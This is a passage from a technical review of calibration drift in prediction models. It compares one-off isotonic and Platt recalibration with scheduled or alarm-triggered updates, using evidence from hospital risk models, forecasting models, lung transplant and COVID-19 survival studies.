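| Labels swapped | 0.199 | 0.187 | 0.181 | 0.187 |

Isotonic regression fitted once had a lower mean error than no correction in every row, but its error rose under every kind of shift. Platt scaling lost all of its advantage when the base rates changed.

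When the inputs changed, the entire increase in mean ECE for isotonic regression came from the three-class datasets, where it rose from 0.023 to 0.164. For the other datasets combined, it fell from 0.043 to 0.033. The increase depends on five randomly generated datasets, so it is weak evidence about input shift in general. The base-rate result is more consistent, because the error rose for every number of classes.

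The label swap is so extreme that it hardly tests the calibration maps. Take a two-class model that is perfectly calibrated before the swap. Among cases with score s, the event happens with frequency s in the unchanged half and 1 − s in the swapped half. If the scores are spread alike in the two halves, the average is

½s + ½(1 − s) = ½

at every score. The scores have lost all their information about the test set as a whole, and ECE is simply the average distance of the predictions from 50%. On the two-class datasets, isotonic regression had a mean ECE of 0.41, which mainly shows that the predictions were confident.

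Petej also trained a neural network on MNIST digits and rotated the second half of the test images by 10 to 90 degrees. The average ECE was 0.049 with temperature scaling and 0.044 without it. The two networks were almost equal at 10 degrees, but at 90 degrees the ECE was 0.092 with scaling and 0.081 without. Scaling also raised the average log loss from 0.66 to 0.79. A temperature above 1 should have helped, since networks tend to remain confident about rotated digits that they misread. The rise in log loss suggests that the fitted temperature was below 1, which sharpened predictions that became overconfident once the images were rotated.

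All these shifts are artificial. In Petej's artificial data, the change happens at once and the test cases are then shuffled, so the order of events hardly matters. Ovadia and colleagues varied the strength of the shift, for example by blurring photographs more heavily, but a stronger shift does not represent a later time. These experiments show that a fixed correction can fail after a large change, but not how quickly one fails in use or whether the changes in real data are large enough to matter.

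### A map fitted on the earliest fifth of the data

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (November 2026) comes closer to that question. It covers 14 general-purpose forecasting models, which predict quantities such as traffic speed or electricity demand without training on the dataset at hand. The recalibration experiments used 42 dataset configurations, giving 588 model-dataset pairs.

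The models give quantiles instead of class probabilities. The 10% quantile of a forecast is the value that the outcome should fall below 10% of the time. If 20% of past outcomes fell below the predicted 10% quantiles, the isotonic map relabels them as 20% quantiles. Calibration error is the average gap between a quantile's stated level and the share of outcomes that fell below it, over nine levels from 10% to 90%. The pooled version of this error combines all steps of a forecast, such as one hour ahead and two hours ahead, while the stepwise version measures each step separately and averages the errors.

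In the main experiment, the map was fitted on the earliest 20% of the forecast windows and applied unchanged to the rest. For comparison, a second experiment drew the 20% at random from the whole period:

| Effect of isotonic regression | Earliest 20% | Random 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs whose stepwise error fell | 62% | 80% |
| Fall in pooled error | 37% | 67% |
| Fall in stepwise error | 19% | 35% |

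The one-off map remained useful on average, but it failed to improve 38% of the pairs, and a random split would have made it look almost twice as effective. Both splits used the same amount of calibration data, so that cannot explain the difference. Random windows come from the same periods as the test windows, whereas the earliest windows may miss later changes and even whole seasons.

The true effect of time order is probably somewhat larger than the gap of 18 percentage points in the first row. Eleven of the 42 configurations contain only one forecast window per series, so they had no earlier windows to use, and both experiments drew a random fifth of the series instead. If those 11 configurations gave about the same results in both experiments, the gap for the other 31 would be about 24 points.

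The map lasted best where the original error was large. Sundial's nominal 80% intervals contained only 40% of the outcomes, and the early map removed 58% of its pooled error, compared with 83% for the random map. For Moirai-Small, which was much better calibrated before correction, the reductions were 9% and 48%. Correcting a large, persistent bias still helps after some drift, but drift more easily outweighs the benefit of correcting a small one.

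The age of the calibration data mattered far more than the kind of calibration map. Picking the best of four methods for each pair in hindsight raised the share of improved pairs only from 62% to 63%.

A correction fitted once can help or hurt, as two forecasts of traffic in Seattle show. On daily data, the 90% intervals from the model Chronos-2 contained 77% of later outcomes before correction and 91% after. On hourly data, the model Moirai-Small had errors of up to 38 percentage points that changed direction with the time of day. A single correction could not fix errors in both directions, and it raised the stepwise error from 0.105 to 0.117.

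These results do not translate directly to classifiers. Every forecast in these tests comes with the same nine levels, so every forecast window helps estimate all nine points of the map. A classifier's map has to estimate how often the event occurs at each score, and there may be few high scores to estimate from. The forecasting models also take the latest values of the series as input, so when demand rises, their forecasts can rise with it and the old map may still be right. A frozen classifier's scores can adjust in this way only if its inputs reflect the change.

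### A negative result measured by ranking

Wu reports in *Split the Labor* (August 2026) that isotonic regression failed to correct a classifier's probabilities on data from a later period. The classifier uses the text attached to a case to estimate whether it will end in success or failure within a given time. Wu fitted the isotonic map on the training split and applied it to the test data, and the AUPRC fell by 0.009. Wu attributes this to a change in the base rate, which made the old map wrong for the test period.

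AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged cases that have the event and recall is the share of events that the model flags. Like the AUC, it depends only on how the model ranks the cases, so probabilities that are too high or too low because the base rate changed cannot by themselves explain the fall.

Isotonic regression applied to the final probability can lower the AUPRC only by creating ties. For example, with one event ranked above one non-event, the AUPRC is 1, but it falls to 0.5 if the map gives both the same probability. Wu fitted the map to a boosted model's own training cases, which can leave an isotonic map with only a few steps, so such ties were likely even without drift. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, Liu (2026) instead fitted isotonic and Platt maps on hundreds of thousands of newer cases, and these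 changed the AUC by at most 0.0002. AUC and AUPRC are different measures, but this suggests that ties need not lower the AUPRC much when the map is fitted on ample data from outside the training set.

The model did have a calibration problem. In the fifth of ten groups ordered by predicted probability, the average prediction was 2%, but 9% of the cases had the event. Wu reports neither an ECE nor a reliability diagram, so it is unclear whether the map reduced or widened that gap. Wu also did not try a fitting window closer to the test period, and warns against concluding that the scores cannot be calibrated. The result is therefore little evidence of how well a one-off map lasts.

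### One-off and refreshed maps side by side

Few studies test both a one-off isotonic regression and a regularly refitted one on the same time-ordered data, so it is hard to judge how much refitting helps. Suppose an uncorrected model has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 and regular refitting lowers it to 0.03. If a single fit would have lowered it to 0.04, the later updates add little and may not be worth the effort. If a single fit would have lowered it only to 0.09, the updates are needed for most of the improvement.

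Several studies include part of this comparison. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compares an isotonic map refreshed every year with no update at all, but it does not test a map fitted once and left in place. Petej's paper compares fixed and refreshed maps, but it uses Platt scaling and artificially induced drift.

Liu comes closest to testing a correction left in place, with calibration maps for advertising clicks fitted on six-hour windows that ended between 0 and 18 hours before the test day. Maps from older windows did not perform steadily worse, but each window also covered a different part of the day, so the effect of age cannot be isolated. Eighteen hours is also a short time for a map meant to stay in place. Liu cites an earlier study of field-aware calibration on the same dataset, in which Platt scaling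 and isotonic regression fitted on two days of clicks worsened calibration within groups of cases over the next two days.

*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an ECE between 0.071 and 0.081 for credit models applied to a different period, and between 0.005 and 0.029 after recalibration with labels from that period. Recalibration removed 64 to 93% of the measured error, which shows how much a fully up-to-date correction could achieve. A lender could not make this correction in practice, because that period's outcomes are unknown when it makes its decisions. A correction fitted earlier might also have removed much of the error, or made it worse, depending on whether the error was already present then.

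## Hospital risk models followed for up to nine years

Sharon Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues built hospital risk models, left them unchanged and tracked their probabilities for up to nine years. They used national records from US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. Because the records came from real patients and stayed in chronological order, these studies show how fast calibration fails in practice, which the artificial shifts in the previous section could not show.

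In the first study, the team trained seven models to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, during a hospital stay. They used admissions from 2003 for training and tested the models on the following years, up to 2012. The models included ordinary logistic regression, versions of it that penalise large coefficients, neural networks, and random forests, which average many decision trees.

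The AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. Over the same period, the share of patients with kidney injury fell steadily from 7.7 to 6.2%. If nothing else had changed, the correct adjustment by 2012 would have been to multiply the odds of every prediction by

(0.062 / 0.938) / (0.077 / 0.923) ≈ 0.79

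A prediction of 10% should then have been 8%, and one of 50% should have been 44%. The average prediction would have been about a quarter too high.

This error grew slowly, by about 0.17 percentage points a year. If a hospital system had reset the intercept every year using the previous year's admissions, its predictions would have been about 0.17 points too high on average in 2012, compared with 1.5 points for the frozen model. Chance would add little to either figure in a national dataset. Annual recalibration would therefore have been frequent enough to correct the average prediction, though not necessarily the errors at particular levels of risk.

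Drift can also be much faster. EuroSCORE predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average prediction rose from 5.6 to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1 to 2.8%. Patients became riskier to operate on, as measured by the model's inputs, but a smaller share of them died, so the relation between inputs and outcome must have changed. An intercept correction fitted at the start and never updated would have lowered the final average prediction only to about 5.6%, twice the observed rate.

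### Why some models drifted less

*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compares the kidney injury models with seven models that predict death within 30 days of admission. The team trained the mortality models on admissions from 2006 and tested them on admissions from 2007 to 2013.

| | Kidney injury | 30-day mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Test years | Up to 2012 | 2007 to 2013 |
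| Discrimination | Held for all models | Held for all models |
| Least calibration drift | Random forest, neural network | Neural network, then random forest and ridge regression |
| Main changes linked to drift | Event rate, predictor effects | Case mix |

Davis looked for causes by comparing the drift with three changes in the patient population: the event rate, the case mix (how common each kind of patient was) and how strongly each predictor was associated with the outcome. In the kidney injury study, the models' overestimates grew as the event rate fell, which explains why all seven erred in the same direction. The models diverged when the predictors' associations with kidney injury changed. The regressions' overestimates kept growing, while those of the random forest and the neural network stayed small.

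*Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (2018) links the mortality models' drift to a different cause, case mix, and not to the event rate or the predictors' effects. The neural network stayed calibrated throughout.

A likely reason is that a change in case mix exposes errors that had cancelled out among patients with the same score. A plain regression adds up the effects of its predictors, so it may give the same score to patients with very different risks. A neural network or random forest can learn to separate those patients, so it makes fewer of these errors.

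But flexibility cannot be the whole explanation, because ridge regression drifted about as little as the random forest in the mortality study. Ridge regression is a logistic regression that shrinks all coefficients towards zero. It has the same additive form as the plain regression, so the shrinkage probably helped, perhaps by making predictions less extreme.

The evidence on causes is correlational, with only seven to nine yearly observations per study, and many trends ran in parallel over those years. As kidney injury became rarer, the VA's patients also became older, took more medicines, and more often had a history of cancer or diabetes. The two accounts of the mortality study also differ in emphasis. Davis's thesis links growing overestimates in all the models to declining event rates and reports some drift in every method, whereas the 2018 paper reports no link with the event rate and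 a stable neural network. In both accounts, the models ranked patients about as well as before but their calibration usually worsened, which is when recalibration should work best.

### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

An analyst with limited recent data cannot easily tell whether a new intercept is enough or the model needs refitting. The most complex update will look best on the data used to fit it because it also fits the noise.

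For regression models, Vergouwe et al. (2017) proposed a closed testing procedure. It first tests a full refit against the old model. If the refit is significantly better, the procedure tests it against the old model with only the intercept updated, and then with both the intercept and slope updated. It stops at the simplest version that the refit is not significantly better than.

In the prostate cancer example, a direct comparison of the refitted model with the old one favoured refitting, but the refitted model had a calibration slope of 0.86 in internal validation, a sign of overfitting. The closed procedure instead selected the simplest kind of update, an intercept change, even though the old model was very badly wrong. The change was 2.58, which multiplies the odds by about 13 and turns a prediction of 5% into 41%.

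Tests of this kind compare how many parameters two regressions have and how well they fit, which does not work for a random forest. Davis (2019), in *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, therefore developed a nonparametric test that works for any model of a yes-or-no outcome. It has four steps:

1. List the possible updates from simplest to most complex: no change, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, a flexible recalibration curve, and a full refit.
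2. Draw a random sample of the recent cases with replacement, carry out every update on it, and make predictions for the cases that the sample left out, usually about 37% of them. Repeat this many times.
3. Pool the predictions for the left-out cases and resample them to estimate how much each update's prediction error could vary by chance.
4. Find the update with the lowest error, then choose the simplest one whose error is not significantly higher.

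The second step tests each update on cases it was not fitted to, which penalises overfitting. The final step favours a simple update unless the data clearly support a more complex one. The options do not include isotonic regression, but the flexible curve has a similar purpose.

In simulations, the test usually chose the update expected from theory. When nothing had changed, it generally chose no update. It chose no update or a modest recalibration after a change in case mix, a new intercept after a change in the event rate, and a refit after a change in the predictors' effects. The chosen updates calibrated the model as well as or better than more complex updates did.

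The test did less well on the VA admissions. When there were few recent cases, it chose simpler updates than later performance justified. With little data, the estimates of error are so uncertain that the test rarely finds a simple update significantly worse than a complex one. A small hospital that used the test might therefore keep adjusting only the intercept for some time after the predictors' effects had changed.

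### Testing against fixed schedules

Davis's team then compared three policies: never updating, refitting the model every year, and making whatever update the test selected. Under the third policy, most updates were recalibrations, made only at intervals, and the predictions were better calibrated than under either fixed policy. The four kinds of model (logistic regression, penalised logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network) differed in when they needed updates and how extensive those updates had to be.

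Annual refitting did worse even though it can correct everything that recalibration can and more. Each refit estimates the whole model again, which introduces new chance errors. A recalibrated model keeps the ranking learned from the original data, and the VA studies had found that this ranking lasted well.

The comparison did not include a policy of recalibrating every year without any test, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right update each time and how much from simply recalibrating. For a slow, steady trend like the fall in kidney injury, a yearly intercept update might have done almost as well with much less effort.

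Refitting carries another risk once doctors act on a model's warnings. If a warning leads to treatment that saves a patient, the records contain a patient with dangerous signs who survived. A model retrained on such records may assign too little risk to those signs. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this with data on 130,000 critical care admissions at two health systems. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) reports that a mortality model lost 9 to 39% specificity after retraining, where specificity is the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged.

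Recalibration uses the same outcomes, so it can lead to a similar error. Suppose 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 40% would die without treatment, but doctors respond to the warning and prevent half of those deaths. A new calibration map would lower the prediction to 20%. That is accurate for patients whose doctors have seen the original warning, but if the lower number no longer triggers treatment, mortality will rise again. The VA studies avoided this problem because they applied the models to past admissions, where doctors had never seen the predictions.

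### An alarm for calibration drift

Updating a model on a fixed schedule may change one that is still accurate or leave a sudden failure uncorrected for months. Davis instead proposes a detector that checks calibration after every outcome and raises an alarm when calibration deteriorates. The detector uses a dynamic calibration curve, which estimates how often the event currently happens at each predicted probability.

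A simple version of such a curve is a Platt scaling map with intercept *a* and slope *b*, which turns the model's prediction p into an estimate q of the current frequency. After each outcome y, coded 0 or 1, the curve moves slightly towards it:

a ← a + η(y − q)

b ← b + η(y − q) × logit(p)

The constant η sets the size of the step. Suppose the curve starts on the diagonal, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and η is 0.01. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, an event raises *a* by 0.008 and a non-event lowers it by 0.002. If 20% of such patients have the event, these changes cancel out on average. If only 10% do, *a* drops by an average of 0.001 per patient, and the curve falls below the diagonal. Davis's curves can take more complicated shapes, and a more refined rule sets their step size.

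Large steps make the curve respond faster but more noisily, as a short fitting window does. The curve responds more slowly when events are rare. In the simple version with *b* held at 1, halving an error in *a* takes about 430 patients if they all have a risk near 20%, and about 3,500 if their risk is near 2%.

For each new patient, the detector records the gap between the model's prediction and the curve. It keeps these gaps in a sliding window and compares the older ones with the newer ones, trying many possible dividing points. If the newer gaps are larger by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm, discards the older part of the window, and suggests the remaining cases for updating the model. The window grows while calibration is stable and shrinks after a change, so the analyst does not have to fix its length in advance.

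In the team's simulations, the detector identified calibration drift accurately, and the windows it suggested contained mostly cases from after the drift began. It also detected drift in a case study with hospital data. A gradual trend is harder to handle because the old data don't stop being relevant at any one moment. With a change of 0.17 percentage points a year, any window long enough to reveal the drift will contain cases from several stages of it.

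Davis designed the detector and the updating test to work together. The detector's alarm indicates when to update and which cases to use, and the test then selects the kind of update. However, an early alarm leaves a short window with few cases, so the test tends to select a simple update. The combination will therefore tend to recalibrate first, even if the model eventually needs refitting. Other researchers have compared alarms with quarterly updates for survival models, which predict the time until an event.

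### One-off Platt scaling in two German hospitals

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) gives a more reassuring picture than the VA studies. It covers delirium, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, a community hospital in Nürtingen (189,775 cases) and a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen (180,976 cases). The researchers trained a separate model for each condition at each hospital. In Nürtingen they trained on data from 2009 to 2017 and tested on data from 2018 to 2021. In Bad Oeynhausen they trained on data from 2017 and 2018 and tested on data from 2019 to 2021.

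The researchers corrected each model only once, with Platt scaling on cases held back from training. Before this correction, the models overestimated risk. Much of this error probably came from training rather than drift. To balance the training data, the researchers discarded patients without the condition until there were five for every patient with it. This raised the base rate to 17%, while only about 2% of patients in Nürtingen had delirium.

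After the correction, ECE showed no clear upward trend for any of the six models. But the calibration curves for delirium and sepsis in Nürtingen departed from the diagonal at higher probabilities, and the sepsis curve in Bad Oeynhausen did so to a lesser extent. ECE gives little weight to errors in that range because few patients have a high predicted risk of a rare condition. The researchers call the departure a calibration shift, but without a clear rise in ECE, it is uncertain how much of it developed over time and how much was there from the first test year.

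The kidney injury curves stayed close to the diagonal. To test whether this was only because kidney injury is more common, the researchers repeated the analysis with fewer patients and with the incidence reduced to that of delirium. Neither change produced a shift. They suspect the labels explain the difference between the conditions. The kidney injury labels followed fixed clinical criteria, whereas those for delirium and sepsis came from diagnosis codes that hospitals assign at discharge, and coding habits can change.

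If that is right, recalibration would raise the predictions when staff begin to recognise and record more delirium, even if patients' true risk stays the same. Recorded delirium did rise in Bad Oeynhausen during a campaign to improve its recognition, and the researchers excluded the years before 2017 partly for that reason.

### More alerts, but similar clinical utility

Alert rates changed more visibly than ECE. The hospitals' alert thresholds were fixed, at 2.67% for sepsis in Nürtingen, for example. The table shows the share of patients who triggered an alert at any time during their stay:

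| Hospital and condition | Incidence, first to last test year | Alert rate, first to last test year | AUC, first to last test year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nürtingen, kidney injury | 14.6% to 17.6% | 22.4% to 26.6% | 0.905 to 0.907 |
| Nürtingen, delirium | 2.2% to 2.6% | 10.8% to 15.4% | 0.976 to 0.962 |
| Nürtingen, sepsis | 1.7% to 1.7% | 11.9% to 17.2% | 0.963 to 0.956 |
| Bad Oeynhausen, kidney injury | 25.2% to 25.6% | 32.7% to 32.8% | 0.908 to 0.914 |
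| Bad Oeynhausen, delirium | 3.3% to 2.9% | 20.6% to 20.5% | 0.947 to 0.936 |
| Bad Oeynhausen, sepsis | 3.7% to 3.9% | 12.8% to 12.8% | 0.974 to 0.984 |

None of the differences in AUC between years was statistically significant. But sepsis alerts in Nürtingen rose by 45% while sepsis was no more common. The number of patients with an alert for every patient with sepsis rose from about seven in 2018 to more than ten in 2021. The rise in alerts began before the COVID-19 pandemic, so the pandemic cannot be its only cause. The researchers think it is probably connected with the growing number of observations in patients' records. Longer stays may also have contributed, since each new prediction gives a patient another chance to cross the threshold.

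To judge whether the models had become less useful, the researchers used decision curve analysis. Its central measure is net benefit. For a threshold t, above which doctors would act, and N patients,

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

The threshold reflects how doctors weigh the two kinds of error. A doctor who acts at a risk of 25% accepts three unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false positive counts a third as much as a true positive. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds and compares the model with treating everyone and treating no one.

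Miscalibration affects net benefit only when it changes a decision. The forty invented cases from earlier had forecasts of 20, 40, 60 and 80% and observed frequencies of 0, 10, 20 and 70%. At a threshold of 25%, doctors using the original forecasts treat thirty patients, ten of whom have the event, for a net benefit of 0.083. With the isotonic correction, they treat only the top ten, seven of whom have the event, and net benefit rises to 0.15. At a threshold of 65%, they treat the same ten patients with or without the correction, so net benefit is the same even though every uncorrected forecast is at least ten points too high.

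In the German study, net benefit at the thresholds of interest did not differ significantly between any two years, for any condition at either hospital. The researchers concluded that the calibration shifts had not affected clinical utility. This is plausible because the shifts were mostly at high probabilities, and the thresholds for delirium and sepsis were below 3%. A patient whose predicted risk is 60% when it should be 40% gets an alert either way. The finding would not apply to a hospital that used the same probabilities to decide who needs an intensive care bed, because the threshold for that decision might be much higher.

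The analysis also removed drift in incidence. To make the years comparable, the researchers increased the incidence in the years with lower rates until it was the same in every year. The test would therefore have understated the decline of a model that had become less useful because its condition had become rarer. This matters because a falling event rate was the change most closely tied to the overestimates of kidney injury in the VA hospitals.

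The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that utility was constant. If Nürtingen's cases were spread evenly over the 13 years of data, only about 180 to 240 patients a year had sepsis, so a moderate decline could have gone undetected.

The low thresholds also make false alarms count for very little. At 2.67%, one true positive counts as much as about 36 false ones. If the Nürtingen sepsis model had flagged every patient with sepsis in both 2018 and 2021, the observed alert rates would mean that net benefit fell from 13.9 to 12.3 per 1,000 patients, or about 11%, even though alerts rose by 45%. The increase may matter more than that to the staff who have to answer the alerts. During the pandemic, another hospital shut down a sepsis model after its alert rate more than doubled.

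## Survival models updated on a schedule or on an alarm

The Veterans Affairs team did not test the simplest schedule, recalibrating at fixed intervals whether or not the model seems to need it. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) compared that policy with several others for predicting death within a year of a lung transplant in the US. Predictions of one-year survival helped determine which candidates received donor lungs, but the allocation score that used them, introduced in 2005, had been updated only twice by 2015.

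The researchers fitted a logistic regression to 2,853 patients who had transplants between 2007 and 2009, of whom 17.8% died within a year. They then went through the 24 quarters from 2010 to 2015, when mortality averaged 13.2%. A typical quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths. After each quarter they updated the model on that quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's:

| Policy | Brier score | AUC | Intercept | Slope | Updates |
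|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | −0.75 | 0.79 | 0 |
| New intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | −0.47 | 0.76 | 24 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | −0.45 | 0.77 | 24 |
| Closed testing procedure | 0.116 | 0.575 | −1.66 | 0.12 | 12 |
| Refit | 0.118 | 0.570 | −1.84 | 0.02 | 24 |

Forecasting 13.2% for every patient would have given a Brier score of about 0.115. The frozen and refitted models both scored worse than that, and only the two kinds of recalibration scored better. Their score of 0.113 is about the best that any model with such weak discrimination could achieve, so the Brier score cannot show how much miscalibration was left.

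Quarterly recalibration corrected the overall level of the predictions but left them too extreme. After recalibration, the calibration intercept was −0.45 and the slope was 0.77. The regression estimates both together, so the negative intercept does not mean that the predictions were too high on average. The two values imply that predictions near 12% were about right, but that 25% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% died, as did 6% of those with a predicted risk of 5%. With the frozen model, only 19% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% died.

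### Fifteen parameters and sixty deaths

Refitting re-estimated 15 parameters each quarter, or one for every four deaths. A rough calculation shows how much harm chance alone would do. Let S be the variance across patients of the log odds that a perfectly fitted model would give. Re-estimating k parameters on n patients with base rate π adds a chance variance of about k / (nπ(1 − π)) to the predicted log odds. On new patients, the calibration slope should then be about

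S / (S + k / (nπ(1 − π)))

An AUC of 0.605 corresponds to an S of about 0.14 if the log odds are roughly normal. For one quarter, nπ(1 − π) is about 53, so refitting adds a chance variance of 15/53, or 0.28, which is twice the variance from real differences between patients. Recalibrating the intercept and slope adds only 2/53, or 0.04.

Schnellinger and colleagues also updated the model every quarter on longer windows, which mixed the newest quarter with older ones. The reported slopes follow the formula fairly closely, except for refitting on a single quarter:

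| Quarters in window | Intercept and slope, formula | Intercept and slope, reported | Refit, formula | Refit, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Rare predictors probably explain the exception. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had a creatinine rise of at least 150%, so those quarters gave no estimate of its effect. If a few patients have such a rise and all of them survive, the fitted coefficient goes towards minus infinity, and the next patient with one gets a predicted risk near zero. A few such predictions can flatten the slope for the whole dataset while hardly changing the ranking. The refitted model's AUC was 0.570, close to the 0.56 that the same calculation gives.

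With eight quarters of data, refitting matched recalibration's Brier score of 0.113 but never beat it. Recalibrating both the intercept and slope also improved, with a slope of 0.92 and an intercept of −0.24. Recalibrating the intercept alone gained little from the longer window because it cannot correct the original model's slope of 0.79.

To get more data for each update, it is better to use a longer window of past data than to wait longer between updates. When the researchers updated every quarter on the previous eight quarters of data, the calibration slope was 0.92 with recalibration of the intercept and slope and 0.76 with refitting. When they updated only every eight quarters, on the data since the last update, the slopes were 0.80 and 0.57.

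Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, obtained a similar result with far better discrimination. They fitted a score to a 2015 survey of US students to classify whether a student had reported a suicide attempt in the past year, then updated this frozen score for each of four later surveys. With 250 labelled students, of whom typically 19 to 27 had reported an attempt, refitting lowered the AUC by about 0.04. Adjusting the intercept gave a better Brier score than refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. Refitting still did worse when the coefficients were shrunk more strongly.

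### Why the closed testing procedure failed

The closed testing procedure should protect against this kind of overfitting, because it refits only when simpler updates are significantly worse. It uses likelihood ratio tests. For each simpler version of the model, the analyst computes

D = 2 × (log likelihood of the refit − log likelihood of the simpler version)

on the recent data. If the simpler version is adequate, D follows a chi-square distribution, with p + 1 degrees of freedom when the simpler version is the old model, p when it has a new intercept, and p − 1 when it has a new intercept and slope. Here p is the number of coefficients apart from the intercept. In the prostate cancer example of Vergouwe and colleagues, D was 326 on 8 degrees of freedom for the old model, so some update was clearly necessary. With a new intercept it was only 7.3 on 7 degrees of freedom, and the procedure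 stopped there.

On single quarters of lung transplants, the procedure left the model unchanged 12 times, recalibrated it seven times and refitted it five times. The refits seem to have harmed calibration. The main results of Schnellinger and colleagues cover seven combinations of update interval and window length. The calibration slopes were 0.75 and 0.77 in the two combinations where the procedure never refitted the model, and ranged from 0.12 to 0.72 in the other five.

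The unnecessary refits arose partly because the chi-square distribution is accurate only with plenty of events. In simulations by Vergouwe and colleagues with five events per coefficient, the procedure updated a correct model 7 or 8% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. At that rate, 24 quarterly tests would produce about two false alarms. Each update also started from the previous one, so the procedure next tested any poor refit it had adopted. It would easily reject that model on new data, perhaps in favour of another refit on 60 deaths. By contrast, a poor estimate of the intercept and slope does no lasting harm, because the next recalibration replaces both and keeps the original ranking.

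### Outcomes that take a year to arrive

The simulated schedule assumes that each patient's one-year outcome is known as soon as the quarter ends. The researchers updated the model on patients who had transplants between January and March 2010 and tested it on those from April to June 2010. But the one-year outcome of a patient operated on at the end of March 2010 may not be known until the end of March 2011, so a hospital could not have used that update until the second quarter of 2011, four quarters later than in the simulation. Schnellinger and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is retrospective and call for prospective studies with different delays between prediction and outcome.

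The delay would probably have made recalibration less effective, but not useless. Average mortality fell by 4.6 percentage points between the two periods, whose midpoints are about four and a half years apart, or roughly one point a year. At that rate, recalibrating on the previous quarter would leave the average prediction about 0.3 points too high, and a further year's delay would raise that to 1.3 points. With 456 patients in the quarter, chance adds a typical error of 1.6 points. The delay would therefore raise the typical combined error from 1.6 to 2.0 points, still less than half the average change in mortality that the frozen model missed.

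A true survival model, which estimates how risk develops over time, can use some information from recent patients sooner. If a patient is alive three months after the operation, that already provides evidence about early mortality, but a model that treats one-year death as a yes-or-no outcome can't use it for another nine months. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes temporal recalibration, a method for populations whose survival is improving. The analyst fits the model to all the data and then re-estimates only the baseline survival curve using data from a recent period.

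### An alarm for COVID-19 predictions

Updating on a schedule suits slow change, but mortality among hospitalised COVID-19 patients fell by half within months. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) instead used an alarm to trigger updates to models of 28-day survival at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York.

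They trained three models on patients admitted in March and April 2020: a custom regression called NOCOS, a penalised logistic regression, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The monitoring and updating then ran, in simulation, on 25,677 patients admitted up to April 2022. It worked as follows:

1. Take the latest 2,000 patients and measure the current model's calibration on them.
2. If the error is above 0.03, fit an update to those 2,000 patients.
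3. Wait until the 28-day follow-up is over before applying the update to new patients.
4. Move the window forward by 500 patients and repeat.

The error measure is the integrated calibration index (ICI), the average distance between the predictions and a smooth curve of observed frequency. It resembles ECE, which uses bins instead of a curve. The lung transplant schedule lacked the wait in the third step, and Levy and colleagues criticise that design as overly optimistic. To measure the effect, they also ran their own simulation with immediate outcomes, which again made performance look too good.

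The table gives the ICI over all 25,677 patients:

| Updating method | NOCOS | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.109 |
| New intercept | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Refit with the same predictors | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| Refit with newly selected predictors | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

All four methods removed more than 80% of the error. The AUC stayed between 0.74 and 0.76 throughout. The team chose a new intercept and slope for the two regressions and a new intercept for XGBoost, because the extra parameters in the more complex methods brought little improvement. Refitting did much better here than with lung transplants, which is to be expected with about 200 deaths in a typical window and only six predictors.

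An intercept was nearly enough because most of the error was in one direction. Subtracting the patients used for development and the first validation from the study's totals gives mortality in each later period:

| Period | Patients | Died within 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Development and first validation, to April 2020 | 9,235 | 23.0% |
| Rest of the period labelled alpha, to June 2021 | 15,774 | 12.1% |
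| Delta, to December 2021 | 3,475 | 9.7% |
| Omicron, to April 2022 | 6,428 | 8.5% |

If the frozen models kept predicting an average mortality near 23%, their predictions were on average about 11 percentage points too high for the rest of the alpha period, 13 during delta and more than 14 during omicron. That fits the models' overall ICI of 0.11 to 0.12. Levy and colleagues found that the updated models' calibration differed only slightly between the variants.

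Judging by these figures, a single recalibration in 2020 might have removed most of the error. Predictions set to the 12.1% average of the later alpha period would have been 2.4 percentage points too high during delta and 3.6 during omicron. The study did not test a one-off correction, and mortality may have varied a good deal within each period, so the benefit of the later updates is unclear.

The frozen models' errors were large enough to make their net benefit negative over a wide range of thresholds, which means that doctors would have done better to treat no one than to follow the predictions. The fall in mortality from 23% to 10.9% implies that a prediction of 20% should have been about 9%, so a doctor who considered treatment worthwhile only above 20% would have treated many patients whose risk was less than half that. With updates, net benefit was generally positive.

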